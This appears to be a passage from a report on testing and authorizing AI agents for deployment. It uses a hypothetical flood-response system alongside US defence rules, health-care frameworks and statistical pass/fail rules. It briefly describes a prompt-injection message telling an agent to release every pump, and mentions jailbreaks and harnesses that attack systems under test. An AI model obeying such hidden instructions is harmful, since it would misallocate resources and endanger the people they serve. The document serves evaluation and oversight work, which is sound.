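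Another claim about mission analysis comes from a vendor and is unverified. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes an item from the defence news site Breaking Defense about an eBook by Scale AI. According to the summary, "a leading defense research organization" found that planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. The summary does not name the organization, and no study design or primary report of the test appears to be public. Scale AI also has an interest in the result, because it works on the agent-based planning programme that the item promotes, as described on its page *Thunderforge AI for American Defense*.

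The figure "36% faster" is also ambiguous. If teams without the agents need ten hours, it could mean that teams with the agents need 36% less time (6.4 hours) or that they do 36% more work per hour and so need about 7.4 hours. A usable report would need to specify which meaning is intended, how many teams took part, how the researchers assigned them, who graded the output, and whether the time included checking the agents' work.

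## Who authorizes deployment and what evidence the rules ask for

The flood office can appoint its own authorizing official and write its own rules, but a military staff or a hospital often has to follow rules or guidance written by others. Such rules and guidance differ in who makes the decision, what test results that person must see, whether they cover agents, and who can waive them. None of the rules or guidance described here sets a score that an agent must reach before deployment.

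### Testing rules in US defence

The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) of the Department of Defense, also named the Department of War since September 2025, issues guidance on testing AI. CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* page lists four frameworks, for models, systems integration, human-systems integration and operations. In the flood example, the first would cover the language model, and the second would cover its connections to the register and the other agents. The third would cover how the duty officer works with the system, and the fourth would cover how the system performs in realistic conditions. An agent tested alone, with its tools and memory, falls somewhere between the first two.

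CDAO presents each framework as a guide to what a test strategy should consider. It also suggests questions for programmes to ask, such as whether their metrics suit the task and whether they have clear indicators for retiring a system. These questions help with planning, but each programme still has to choose its own metrics and decide what results are good enough.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets binding procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. An operational test agency plans and runs the tests, and the programme manager must give it access to the developer's data and model specifications. The results inform the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a programme may move to its next stage. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who heads the department's independent test office, approves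 exceptions for systems on that office's oversight list.

Under the manual, testers must keep an "independent test dataset" that shares no item with the development data and that developers never see. The dataset uses existing scenarios, such as those written for defence planning, and must allow for erroneous inputs and conditions absent from training. The flood office similarly holds back three exercises. Its rule is stricter, because two cases from the same exercise would probably count as separate items under the manual, even though one can reveal the answer to the other.

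Testers must also check whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. The programme manager must decide in advance what will trigger new tests after the system enters service. Test organizations must support monitoring in service, including ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance gets worse.

All this would suit the flood agent well, but the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning. An agent built on a language model thus falls outside the department's most detailed rules for operational tests of AI. The exclusion is slightly odd, because the manual also tells testers to plan for hallucinations, a typical fault of generative AI. The department promised to update the manual when test procedures for the excluded methods mature. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances* list,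 which has entries as late as July 2026, shows no change to the manual since December 2024.

The exclusion doesn't exempt such agents from all testing. A separate manual, 5000.96, covers operational tests of software, and a programme could follow the AI manual voluntarily. But the AI manual sets no pass mark. It calls for metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, and refers to the performance levels in each programme's own requirements. If the requirements for a planning agent don't specify how often it may be wrong, the testers have no standard for deciding whether it fails.

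### Permission to join a network

Before a system can run on a government network, a cybersecurity authorizing official must decide that it is secure enough and grant it an authorization to operate (ATO). An ATO is easy to confuse with a finding that the system does its job well, because people call both approval.

The flood agent could receive an ATO because it has strong access controls, complete logs and no known security faults, and still send every boat to the wrong side of the river. An agent that allocates boats perfectly could be refused an ATO because an outsider can alter its instructions. The flood office needs to decide both whether the agent is secure and whether it allocates boats well, and evidence for one decision is mostly useless for the other.

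Security and decision quality overlap when an attack changes the agent's decisions. For example, a message with hidden instructions to release every pump exploits a security weakness and also produces a bad allocation. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 1512, which requires the department to adopt a security policy for all its AI systems. The policy must address poisoned data, unauthorized access and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. An agent that resists every jailbreak may still misread an ordinary message about a bridge.

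Authorization is also slow. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), writing in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy publication, say it can take 12 to 18 months. If a developer releases a new model every three months, a model could be four to six versions out of date by the time it is authorized. Section 1521 of the same act sets mandatory deadlines for officials who authorize cloud-hosted systems. Congress has also provided for reciprocity, under which one military service accepts another's authorization, but Kane and Chaudhry say this remains largely an aspiration.

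Reciprocity makes more sense for security than for performance. If the Army has checked an agent's software for security faults, much of that work is still valid on a similar Air Force network. But the Air Force could learn little about how well the agent plans flights from the Army's evidence that it plans road convoys well.

### Weapons

Another policy, Directive 3000.09, which the department last updated in 2023, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Where it applies, operational test plans must satisfy both the directive and the manual, so good results in a general AI test are not enough for a weapon.

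An agent that drafts plans for a staff is probably not a weapon system, even if some of the plans propose targets. The boundary is harder to draw when the agent's output goes almost directly to an autonomous munition. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, Senator Joni Ernst raised this at a hearing in May 2026, saying the department was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the directive "absolutely needs updating". He wanted the policy to distinguish between levels of risk and expected it to change more often than in the past.

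Lawfare reports that section 1061 of the 2026 act increases congressional oversight of the department's use of autonomous weapons, including its legal analysis. LawAI, a legal research organization, also lists a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons among the act's notable parts. Such oversight lets Congress question a decision, but it doesn't set a performance standard for testers to apply.

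### The January 2026 strategy

In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Department of War to adopt AI much faster. His memorandum (Department of War, 2026) explicitly covers agents. Agent Network is one of its seven priority projects. Another, Enterprise Agents, is supposed to produce a playbook for developing and deploying agents in office work.

In a memorandum, Hegseth told CDAO to arrange with AI companies for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. Kane and Chaudhry describe this as a requirement to adopt new models within 30 days. The memorandum is a little weaker than that, because it requires a process that makes such deployment possible but doesn't require every new model to enter service. But officials who must report monthly on "deployment velocity" will feel pressure to use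 that process.

The memorandum also created a Barrier Removal Board under the under secretary for research and engineering. The board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes authorizations to operate as well as test and evaluation. The board could presumably waive parts of Manual 5000.101, which is department policy, but not the operational testing laws behind it. This would affect accountability because exceptions for systems on the oversight list go to the independent test office under the manual, while the board belongs to an office responsible for developing technology.

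Hegseth required CDAO to set criteria for "robust experimentation" and to measure how much people use each system and how it affects their missions. Future funding will depend mainly on those two measures. Usage is a poor guide to quality, though, because officers will also make heavy use of an agent they trust too readily.

The department will also review the funding of exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI. If planners respond by including agents in more exercises, testers could gain new records of how staff work with them, but those records will be less useful when planners add an agent merely to protect their budget.

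### The dispute over speed

Hegseth bases his case for speed on competition with other countries. In the memorandum, he argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he calls slow testing and authorization "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The argument has some force, because if a new agent really is better, a staff that waits 18 months for it will make worse plans in the meantime.

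Hegseth also expects the department to learn more from use than from long preparation. Small teams give operators tools, get feedback within days and issue updates. This feedback is good at revealing slow software, missing data and confusing screens, but much worse at revealing errors that operators don't notice. The flood office plants faulty proposals in its exercise to test for those errors.

Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers deserved to go, but they criticise the department for removing them without building the capacity to test what it now adopts. They point out that Hegseth cut the independent test office's staff roughly in half in May 2025, and that the office later dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. CDAO's Responsible AI Office took on much of the work of checking AI systems, but it lost staff to a resignation programme and a return-to-office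 order.

At the end of August, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the department was also ending its public reports on weapons tests. The department says the cuts to the test office will save money, while critics expect costly mistakes. Without public reports, outsiders will find it harder to judge which side is right.

Kane and Chaudhry say a presidential memorandum of June 2026 made matters worse. It named AI assurance as one of four priorities and called for standard test methods, but gave no office responsibility for assurance and directed no money to it. It also pressed for new models to be deployed within a month. They also say the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects and made no statement about their status.

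Kane and Chaudhry's evidence on performance is weaker. In 2024 evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the targeting system Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures are two years old and concern object recognition, so they provide little evidence about agents that read documents and write plans. Kane and Chaudhry use them mainly to show that nothing newer is public. They also cite a test in which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. A planning agent that can look facts up should do better, but finding out how much better would require testing it.

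The article is advocacy by two outsiders. Its claim that no part of the Pentagon has enough capacity to evaluate generative AI independently is their judgment, but the staff cuts and the department's attempt to buy evaluation tools in March 2026 make it plausible.

Whether 30 days is too short depends on what testing materials an office already has when a new model comes out. If the flood office has its cases, rubrics, calibrated graders and minimum scores ready, it can run all 240 cases on the model in a few days and have officers check the critical errors within a week or two. A new staffed exercise with twelve duty officers would be difficult to arrange in the remaining time. An office without a baseline would have to spend the whole month deciding what to test. Hegseth's target is much more reasonable for organizations that have already invested in testing, and Kane and Chaudhry's main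 complaint is that the department has cut that investment.

### What Congress has asked for

In section 1533 of the 2026 act, Congress requires a team led by the head of CDAO to write a standard framework for assessing AI, with performance standards, test procedures, documentation and security requirements. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. The full text of the section appears in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI policies.

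| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose organizations to lead on AI in each area of work |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major AI systems |

The framework is due almost 17 months after Hegseth's memorandum. On a 30-day schedule, the department could adopt many new models before it has a common standard for judging them.

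The duty to assess also covers fewer systems than the word "major" suggests. A system counts only if it has at least 500 users a year, supports the department's operations or other functions, and is part of or materially affects an important information system. The user minimum identifies widely used software reasonably well but dangerous software poorly. An agent that 200 planners use to choose targets would not be covered, however serious its mistakes could be, while a personnel tool with thousands of users might qualify.

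Section 1533 also does not make assessment a condition of deployment. It excludes systems that are still in testing, and the department can keep using a major system while its assessment is pending. The section refers to "models" and "systems" but not agents, though the team could still write separate rules for them.

Other parts of the act may help testers. The Congressional Research Service notes that section 1534 creates a task force for AI "sandboxes", isolated computing environments for experiments and training. Under section 1507, the department must give Congress a certification before it eliminates certain cyber assessment teams that support operational tests. Section 6603 calls for testing standards for common uses of AI in the intelligence agencies, including performance and safety standards.

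Committees in both chambers approved further proposals for the 2027 act in June 2026. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes a House proposal to speed up the security authorization and deployment of AI models, together with a programme for reporting AI incidents. Testers could turn each incident report into a new test case. The Senate committee's bill explicitly mentions agents and would create a department-wide "ecosystem" for deploying them, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. It would also make the services follow the same cybersecurity process.

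### Buying an evaluation system

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, asked companies to propose an evaluation harness, meaning the software that runs the tests, not the scaffold around an agent. Michael Peck reports in Military Times that the harness must work with any contractor's AI, simulate damaged networks and launch automated attacks on the system under test. It must also compare people alone, AI alone and people working with AI.

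ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* adds that the harness must support tests of agents. The companies must also supply methods for building benchmarks that resist gaming and can work with secret material. These methods must produce clear scoring criteria and "fair performance baselines" based on open models, which anyone can download.

This is the closest any of these US defence documents comes to an evaluation baseline for agents. But it is a request for proposals, so it describes what the department wanted in March, not what it has. A baseline from open models also only provides a comparison and doesn't set a minimum standard. Peck writes that the benchmarks should establish what counts as a good score, so someone will have to make that judgment for each mission.

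The department should connect the complete agent, not just the model, to the harness so that the results apply to the agent its staff will use.

### Civil and international frameworks

Some newer frameworks deal with agents directly. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) followed a meeting of AI researchers, companies and government institutes in May. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under the fourth, "validated deployment", an agent's tests and release criteria should depend on how much it can do alone, what it can access and how sensitive its field of work is.

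Under the principle, developers build the test environments and grading methods. The organization that deploys the agent sets the criteria, decides how much autonomy to grant and specifies when to expand or restrict it. Independent evaluators then check whether the agent meets the criteria in realistic conditions. When agents from several developers work together, the developers may have to test them jointly, although commercial secrecy can make this difficult.

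The flood office therefore needs less evidence for an agent that only proposes allocations than for one that places holds, and it would need far more for one that could dispatch boats itself. Bengio and colleagues also want criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing an agent, rather than a single, permanent approval. They describe a practice from Amazon's cloud business in which a system automatically reduces its own autonomy after a security event.

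The consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, but it is not binding, and many of its examples come from companies' descriptions of their own practices. It is therefore better evidence of what experts recommend than of what organizations do.

Bengio and colleagues also compare government frameworks. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls for reviewing minimum performance and risk thresholds before a "go/no-go" decision. China's AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0 classifies systems by how critical the situation is, how capable the AI is and how widely people use it. Article 60 of the EU's AI Act sets conditions for testing high-risk systems, including registration, participants' consent and plans for withdrawal. These conditions mainly protect people during a test, so a system could meet all of them and still perform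 badly.

Singapore has gone further with agents. Its Government Technology Agency's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework starts with an agent's abilities, which it groups into thinking, interacting and operating. In the flood example, reading forecasts, messaging the transport agent and placing holds would each carry different risks and need different safeguards. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI warns that agents working together can produce unpredictable results and failures that spread from one agent to another. Both frameworks are useful for deciding what to test, but the right level of performance still depends on the organization.

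### Health care

CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, from the Coalition for Health AI, is much more specific about measurement. Its working group on agents recommends dozens of metrics for developers and health-care organizations. One of them, the autonomy index, is

autonomy index = reference steps completed correctly without human help ÷ all reference steps.

Experts define the reference steps for a task, and they may accept several plans. The agent also has to stay within its permissions. Suppose a flood task has ten reference steps. If the agent completes seven correctly by itself and asks the duty officer for help with three, its index is 0.7.

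A second agent that completes seven steps correctly and gets the other three wrong also scores 0.7, although it is far more dangerous. The index can also rise as an agent gets worse. If the first agent guesses the three remaining steps instead of asking for help, and gets one right and two wrong, its index rises to 0.8. CHAI therefore recommends reporting unsafe and incorrect steps separately. With that addition, the index is useful for planning staff time because it shows how much work an agent takes over, but it should not be used to judge whether the agent is safe.

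CHAI sets no minimum for the index and warns that the figures it lists for other metrics are "not universal pass/fail cut points". These figures come from published studies, and some are very low. On PhysicianBench, a set of 100 long tasks with patient records, the best model succeeded 46% of the time on its first attempt. A hospital that adopted this figure as its minimum would accept an agent that failed more than half of its tasks. CHAI also notes that the study cited for the share of callers who hang up on a scheduling agent does not support limits of 5% or 8%, and it asks for a better source before anyone uses a number.

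It recommends instead that each organization start from a local baseline and revise its thresholds as its patients and its use of the agent change. The advice is sound because a clinic for routine check-ups and an emergency department can tolerate very different errors. But it also lets a hospital that badly wants to buy an agent choose a threshold the agent can meet.

CHAI also asks organizations to check whether their tests cover everything they need to know for the decision. A review it cites found that 83% of studies of agents used technical metrics, 53% assessed safety, and 30% measured how people experienced or worked with the agent. Only 15% combined technical and human measures. A hospital relying on published studies would therefore often know whether an agent finished its task but not whether nurses could work with it.

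### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Who decides | Evidence | Names agents? | Sets a performance score? | Who may waive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoD Manual 5000.101 | Milestone decision authority | Operational tests with withheld data | No, and excludes generative AI | No, leaves it to each programme | DOT&E, for systems on its oversight list |
| Authorization to operate | Cybersecurity authorizing official | Security of the system | No, applies to systems in general | No | Barrier Removal Board, where no law applies |
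| January 2026 strategy | Leaders of each project | Speed, usage and effect on missions | Yes | No | The Secretary, who issued it |
| Section 1533 | Secretary of Defense, with a team led by CDAO | Assessment of major systems by 2028 | No | Not yet; standards due June 2027 | No waiver in the section |
| Singapore Consensus | The deploying organization | Realistic tests and independent checks | Yes | No | Voluntary |
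| CHAI framework | The health-care organization | Task, safety and human measures | Yes | No, recommends local thresholds | Voluntary |

The precise numbers in the US defence documents are deadlines and user counts, such as 30 days to deploy a model or 500 users for a major system. From these documents alone, an official can show that a deployment was late, but not that the agent was too unreliable to deploy.

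A single national pass mark would not solve this, because a 90% success rate might be ample for an agent that orders sandbags but dangerously low for one that assigns rescue boats. Regulators could instead require organizations to set a pass mark for each use before testing begins, publish it or file it with an independent body, and explain any later change. CDAO's team could do this under Section 1533, which calls for performance standards and for levels of assessment based on risk. Until the team finishes, a programme could run every test in Manual 5000.101 and find that its agent succeeds 60% of the time, but have no standard in the manual for judging whether that is enough.

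## Turning test results into an authorization decision

No official rule sets the score the flood office's system must reach, so the office has to write its own decision rule. It also has to explain why results from test cases should carry over to a real flood.

### The assurance case

That explanation is the argument of an assurance case, which links the evidence to a claim about a stated use of the system.

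The claim "the flood system is safe" is too vague to test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends a claim that names the versions of the system and its models, the tasks, the tools, the operating conditions, the division of authority and the acceptable risk. The flood office might claim that version 3 of its system gives sound advice on river floods as long as a duty officer approves every release and each depot reports at least once an hour. An official can see that this claim does not cover a night when the telephones are down.

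The argument then has to justify each step from the tests to real use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses "defeater" to mean anything that would undo a claim, and lists defeaters beside the claims they threaten, as the flood office can do in its own argument.

| Step in the argument | Reason to accept it | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
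| The test cases resemble the floods the system will face | They cover the kinds of flood named in the claim | Real messages are much messier than exercise messages |
| Officers will use the system that testers ran | The office recorded every version and setting | The agents' memory has grown since the test |
| Officers will review proposals as carefully as they did in the exercise | Some planted errors came after long runs of sound proposals | On a bad night, 40 proposals arrive in an hour |
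| The graders recognized critical errors | An officer checked every reported error and a sample of the rest | The judge model and the officer miss the same kind of error |

An assurance case can also support a smaller decision than deployment. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* works through a case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp, where a manager has to decide whether to fund more work. The case's conclusion is that RobotCorp could later argue that the agent is safe to deploy, once it has added certain controls and shown that they work, not that the agent is safe to deploy now. An unfinished case would help the flood office decide which test to pay for next.

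### What current test methods can support

Richard and colleagues examined whether established test methods can support such arguments for military agents. They screened 26 public documents, mainly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice if the document made clear what testers examined, at which stage and against which criterion. In July and August 2026 they also interviewed about a dozen specialists, found through personal contacts, for 30 to 60 minutes each.

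The paper uses descriptions of the methods to identify eight assumptions a tester has to make about a system for the results to mean anything. It argues that agents weaken all eight.

| What testers assume | How the flood system could weaken it |
|---|---|
| They can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two boat transfers look alike, but one leaves a care home without a boat |
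| They know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which reports to look up |
| The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | A neighbouring district connects its own agent after the test |
| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | One early choice affects every later step |
| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | The agent's memory grows without a new software version |
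| The objective stays the same | The agent reorders its priorities as the water rises |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | Two sound plans conflict when combined |
| An operator can step in and prevent harm | Proposals arrive faster than the officer can read them |

Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods don't support a broad claim about a whole system, such as "the planning system is reliable". A programme could complete every required test and still have little reason to expect the system to behave the same way in service.

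They think narrower claims may still be defensible and list ten. One is that an agent can be trusted in a limited role under stated conditions. Another is that evaluators can recognize an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable. A third is that software checks high-consequence actions against written rules before they take effect. But many of the methods that might support these claims come from preprints, and nobody has validated them for military command.

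None of the ten claims covers the operator's ability to supervise. Richard and colleagues left this out because it requires studies of human operators, which their sources did not include. They call this omission the largest gap. The flood office's claim depends on its duty officer, so the office can't rely on their review for that part of the argument and needs results from its own staffed exercise.

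Richard and colleagues studied documents and ran no experiments, so the 240 practices show how widely they read, not how many methods failed when tried on an agent. Secret programmes or informal practice at test ranges may already have closed some of the gaps. The review is therefore a good checklist for an official, who can ask how an assurance case deals with each of the eight assumptions, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a particular system is to fail.

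### A decision rule

The office should set its thresholds, grading rules and statistical assumptions before the test. Otherwise, if testers report that 92% of the flood system's decisions were acceptable, officials will judge whether that is good enough by whether they already favored the system.

The thresholds also determine how many cases the office needs. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate networks, bases its number of runs on the goal of showing that an agent causes damage in fewer than 1% of them. This takes a few hundred runs without damage in each condition. *ANI-Gamut* also preregisters its analysis plan.

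The flood office needs separate thresholds for four measures:

- **Critical errors:** the share of cases in which the system makes one.
- **Task quality:** the share of acceptable decisions that officers release when they use the system.
- **Reliability:** the share of cases in which the system succeeds in all five repeated runs.
- **Operator performance:** the share of planted critical errors that officers stop.

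After the test, the office compares each threshold with a confidence limit instead of the average. It uses the upper limit for errors and the lower limit for successes. In *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents after changes, an agent passes if its whole confidence interval is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the verdict is "inconclusive". In one example, an agent with 50 trials and a threshold of 0.85 had a lower limit of 0.789, so the verdict was inconclusive. The office then needs to test the agent on more cases, but an agent that fails needs to be improved.

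This standard is hard to meet with a small test. If the flood office's cases provide as much information as 50 independent ones and 92% of the decisions are acceptable, the lower 95% limit is only about 83%. To show that the true rate is above 90%, the office would need about 98% of the decisions in the test to be acceptable. It should calculate this while it can still plan a larger test.

A model can also pass a small test by luck. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a harmful-output rate of 0.1% would complete AdvBench, a public safety test, with no failures 59% of the time. None of the eight test suites in the study is large enough to reduce that chance to 5%, but seven are large enough if the rate is 1%.

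A percentage also needs the count behind it, because without one, a reported 0% may be a small rate rounded down. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how AI developers report results at or near zero. Some of the counts they give are of tasks that a model attempted up to 30 times each, so those counts can't be used as the number of independent trials.

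Four separate 95% limits, one for each threshold, don't give 95% confidence that all four are correct. In the worst case, the joint confidence is only 80%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which also sets separate thresholds for critical errors, recommends stricter individual limits when a joint guarantee is necessary. For 95% joint confidence, each of the four limits would need 98.75% confidence. The flood office needs this correction only if it wants to present all four limits as a joint finding. It can require a system to pass all four tests without the correction, because a system that truly breaches one threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing all four.

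The official can authorize the system if it meets every threshold for the powers the office has requested. If it meets the thresholds only for a smaller set of powers or conditions, the official can authorize it with those limits. If it doesn't meet the thresholds for any smaller set, the official refuses. The office should define the smaller sets before the test too. Otherwise the official could choose limits to fit whatever the system happened to get right, and would overestimate how well it will perform within them.

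The office's stop rule applies regardless of the scores. Besides confirmed critical errors, it should cover other events, perhaps including contact with an outside system and any new action after an order to stop. An officer has to confirm each critical error because graders often disagree about them. After a stop, the office has to find the cause, fix it and test the new version on new cases.

A rule that allows no critical errors will sometimes block a good system. A system with a true critical error rate of 1% has about a 40% chance of making at least one such error in 50 independent cases. To show that the rate is below 5%, an office needs 59 independent cases if it allows no errors and 93 if it allows one.

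### Justifying the thresholds

A threshold should depend on how much harm an error does, how often the system has a chance to make one, and how well the present process works. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) say that whether a 5% error rate is tolerable depends on whether the AI controls a lethal weapon or only makes recommendations.

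For the flood agent, a wrong hold keeps a pump or boat from everyone else until somebody notices. Suppose that officers' own holds cause harm about twice a year, that the agent would place 200 holds a year, and that one wrong hold in five would go unnoticed until somebody needed the equipment. To do no more harm than the officers do now, the agent's error rate must not exceed

harmful holds per year ÷ (holds per year × share unnoticed) = 2 ÷ (200 × 0.2) = 5%.

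The office applies this limit to critical errors of every kind, which is cautious because some of them don't involve a hold.

Advice can have a looser error limit because an officer reads it before acting. Suppose the office allows critical errors in up to 10% of proposals and requires officers to stop at least 80% of them. Then at most 2% of decisions would contain a critical error. If officers working alone make critical errors in 4% of similar cases, even the worst permitted result would halve that rate.

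These rates come from exercise cases. The office would have to reweight the rates by how often each situation occurs in service to predict how many errors it will see in a year, as with the dam releases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes this reweighting.

The calculation shows which assumptions need more evidence. If people missed half of all wrong holds instead of a fifth, the limit for holds would fall from 5% to 2%. With 20 cases per exercise and a correlation of 0.2 within each exercise, the office would need 36 exercises without a critical error to show that the agent meets that limit. The office could first plant some wrong holds in an exercise and count how many of them people notice, which would take much less work.

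The office should not combine the four measures into one composite score. If 100% of cases are free of critical errors, 100% of decisions are acceptable, and the system succeeds on 100% of cases in all five runs, but officers stop only 60% of the planted errors, the average is 90%. That looks like a pass, even though officers miss 40% of the errors they are meant to catch.

Browne and Bailey avoid this by requiring a system to meet a minimum on each of five criteria: alignment with commanders' intent, justified confidence, governance, data and human readiness. They give no numbers for these minimums and concede that how much alignment is enough is partly a value judgment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) allows developers to combine several thresholds if they declare the formula in advance. Declaring it makes the weights visible, but a good result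 on one measure can still offset a bad result on another. A composite score is more useful for choosing between systems that have already passed every threshold.

### READY: reliability, oversight and cost

An official can also authorize an agent on condition that people review part of its work. READY, the framework that Chatrath and colleagues applied to questions about patients' records, tests an agent together with a rule for deciding which answers a person reviews.

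The researchers used a random half of the 750 cases to choose a cut-off for each agent's stated confidence, and held back the other 375. Answers below the cut-off go to a clinician, and the system accepts the rest automatically. The reliability of the combination is

share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy after review.

With Claude Sonnet 5, 70.4% of the held-out answers were accepted, and the published figures imply that about 83.7% of those were right. The other 29.6% would go to clinicians, who were assumed in the study to get 90% of them right. The overall reliability is therefore 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.90, or about 85.6%.

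The cost per case is that of running the agent plus the share of cases reviewed times the cost of one review. Chatrath and colleagues chose the cheapest cut-off that beat the target by five percentage points in the development half. They then kept that cut-off fixed, and the combination qualified only if its lower 95% limit reached the target in the held-out half.

At a target of 76%, 15 of the 16 agents qualified. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, qualified only because its rule sent every case to a clinician, which the researchers don't count as deployment. GLM-5.2 needed the least review, at 10.9%, but did not qualify because the lower limit on its reliability was 72.5%. An official who looked only at its estimated reliability of 76.2% would have accepted it.

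Across a range of targets, 95% of the rules chosen with the five-point margin qualified, compared with 46% of those chosen without it. A cut-off that only just meets the target on development cases has probably benefited from luck, and often falls short on new cases.

The biggest weakness is that no clinician reviewed any of the answers. The 90% accuracy for clinicians is an assumption, and they would review the cases on which the agents were least confident, which may also be harder for people. If clinicians were right only 80% of the time, the average share of cases needing review would rise from 53% to 76%. Chatrath and colleagues report how accurate clinicians would have to be for each frozen rule to qualify. The minimum is 68% for Sonnet 5 and 89% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

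The lower limits are also slightly too optimistic because they were calculated with the share of cases sent for review held fixed. That share would vary in a new sample, and the calculation should allow for this according to the paper's description of the method. The 76% target would still let an audit get almost one case in four wrong, and it is only an illustration that doesn't come from an analysis of harm to patients.

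The flood office could use READY's approach to let the agent place holds when it is confident and ask the officer otherwise. Chatrath and colleagues evaluated different confidence cut-offs on saved runs, but the office would have to run the system again for each cut-off, because each hold changes what happens next. READY allows for such reruns in principle, but its published test covers only reviews of finished answers.

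### The flood office's decision

The final test needs new cases because the developers used the office's own cases to fix faults in how the agents interacted. Suppose neighbouring districts lend the office records of 12 exercises that the developers have never seen, and the office again writes 20 cases from each. Twelve officers then handle 20 cases each with the system, and each officer also receives five planted errors. Before the test, the office sets its thresholds and assumes a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same exercise or the same officer.

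| Measure | Threshold | Result | 95% limit | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical errors, for advice | At most 10% | 0 of 240 | 5.8% | Yes |
| Critical errors, for holds | At most 5% | 0 of 240 | 5.8% | No |
| Acceptable decisions | At least 90% | 235 of 240 | 91% | Yes |
| Success in all five runs | At least 80% | 222 of 240 | 83% | Yes |
| Planted errors stopped | At least 80% | 58 of 60 | 86% | Yes |

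The system made no critical errors in the 240 cases, but given the assumed correlation, they provide only as much evidence as 50 independent cases. A system with a true critical error rate of 5% would have a 7.7% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of making no critical errors in 50 independent cases, which is above the 5% maximum in the office's rule. The official therefore authorizes the system to give advice but not to place holds.

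The office can calculate how much more evidence it needs. It has to find the smallest number of independent cases, n, for which

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

This gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4, so the office needs 59 independent cases. Each exercise still has 20 cases and a correlation of 0.2, so the design effect stays at 4.8. Fourteen exercises would be equivalent to 280 ÷ 4.8 = 58.3 independent cases, which is just too few. Fifteen would be equivalent to 300 ÷ 4.8 = 62.5, and if none of the 300 cases contained a critical error, the upper limit would be 4.7%.

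The office may add three exercises after seeing the first result, as long as the agent does not change in the meantime. This is acceptable because the original 240 cases still count and one critical error anywhere in the 300 would prevent a pass. The office could also have met the limit with 240 cases by taking 15 from each of 16 exercises, which would be statistically equivalent to 63 independent cases.

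To withhold the power, the office should remove the agent's write access to the equipment register, since an instruction not to place holds might fail. Losing a tool can change how an agent plans, so testers need to rerun the cases without it before the system goes into service. Under this restriction, another agency could commit a pump while the officer is still reading the proposal. The office should record how often this happens, since frequent losses would be a good reason to pay for the three extra exercises.

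### Expiry and retesting

An authorization should have an end date and an owner. Richard and colleagues recommend both where the evidence leaves uncertainty, because some evidence can be gathered only once the system is in use, so the decision to deploy remains open to review. The flood office's authorization might last for one flood season, name the head of operations as its owner, and end early after any critical error in use.

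Some changes should trigger a new test before the end date. READY distinguishes changes that require only a new calculation from those that require new grading or new runs.

| Change | What the office does |
|---|---|
| A different threshold or cost of review | Recalculates from the stored results |
| A corrected rubric | Regrades the stored runs, if the logs contain everything the new rubric needs |
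| A new model, tool, instruction or partner agent | Runs the cases again |
| A new kind of flood in the operating envelope | Writes new cases and runs them |

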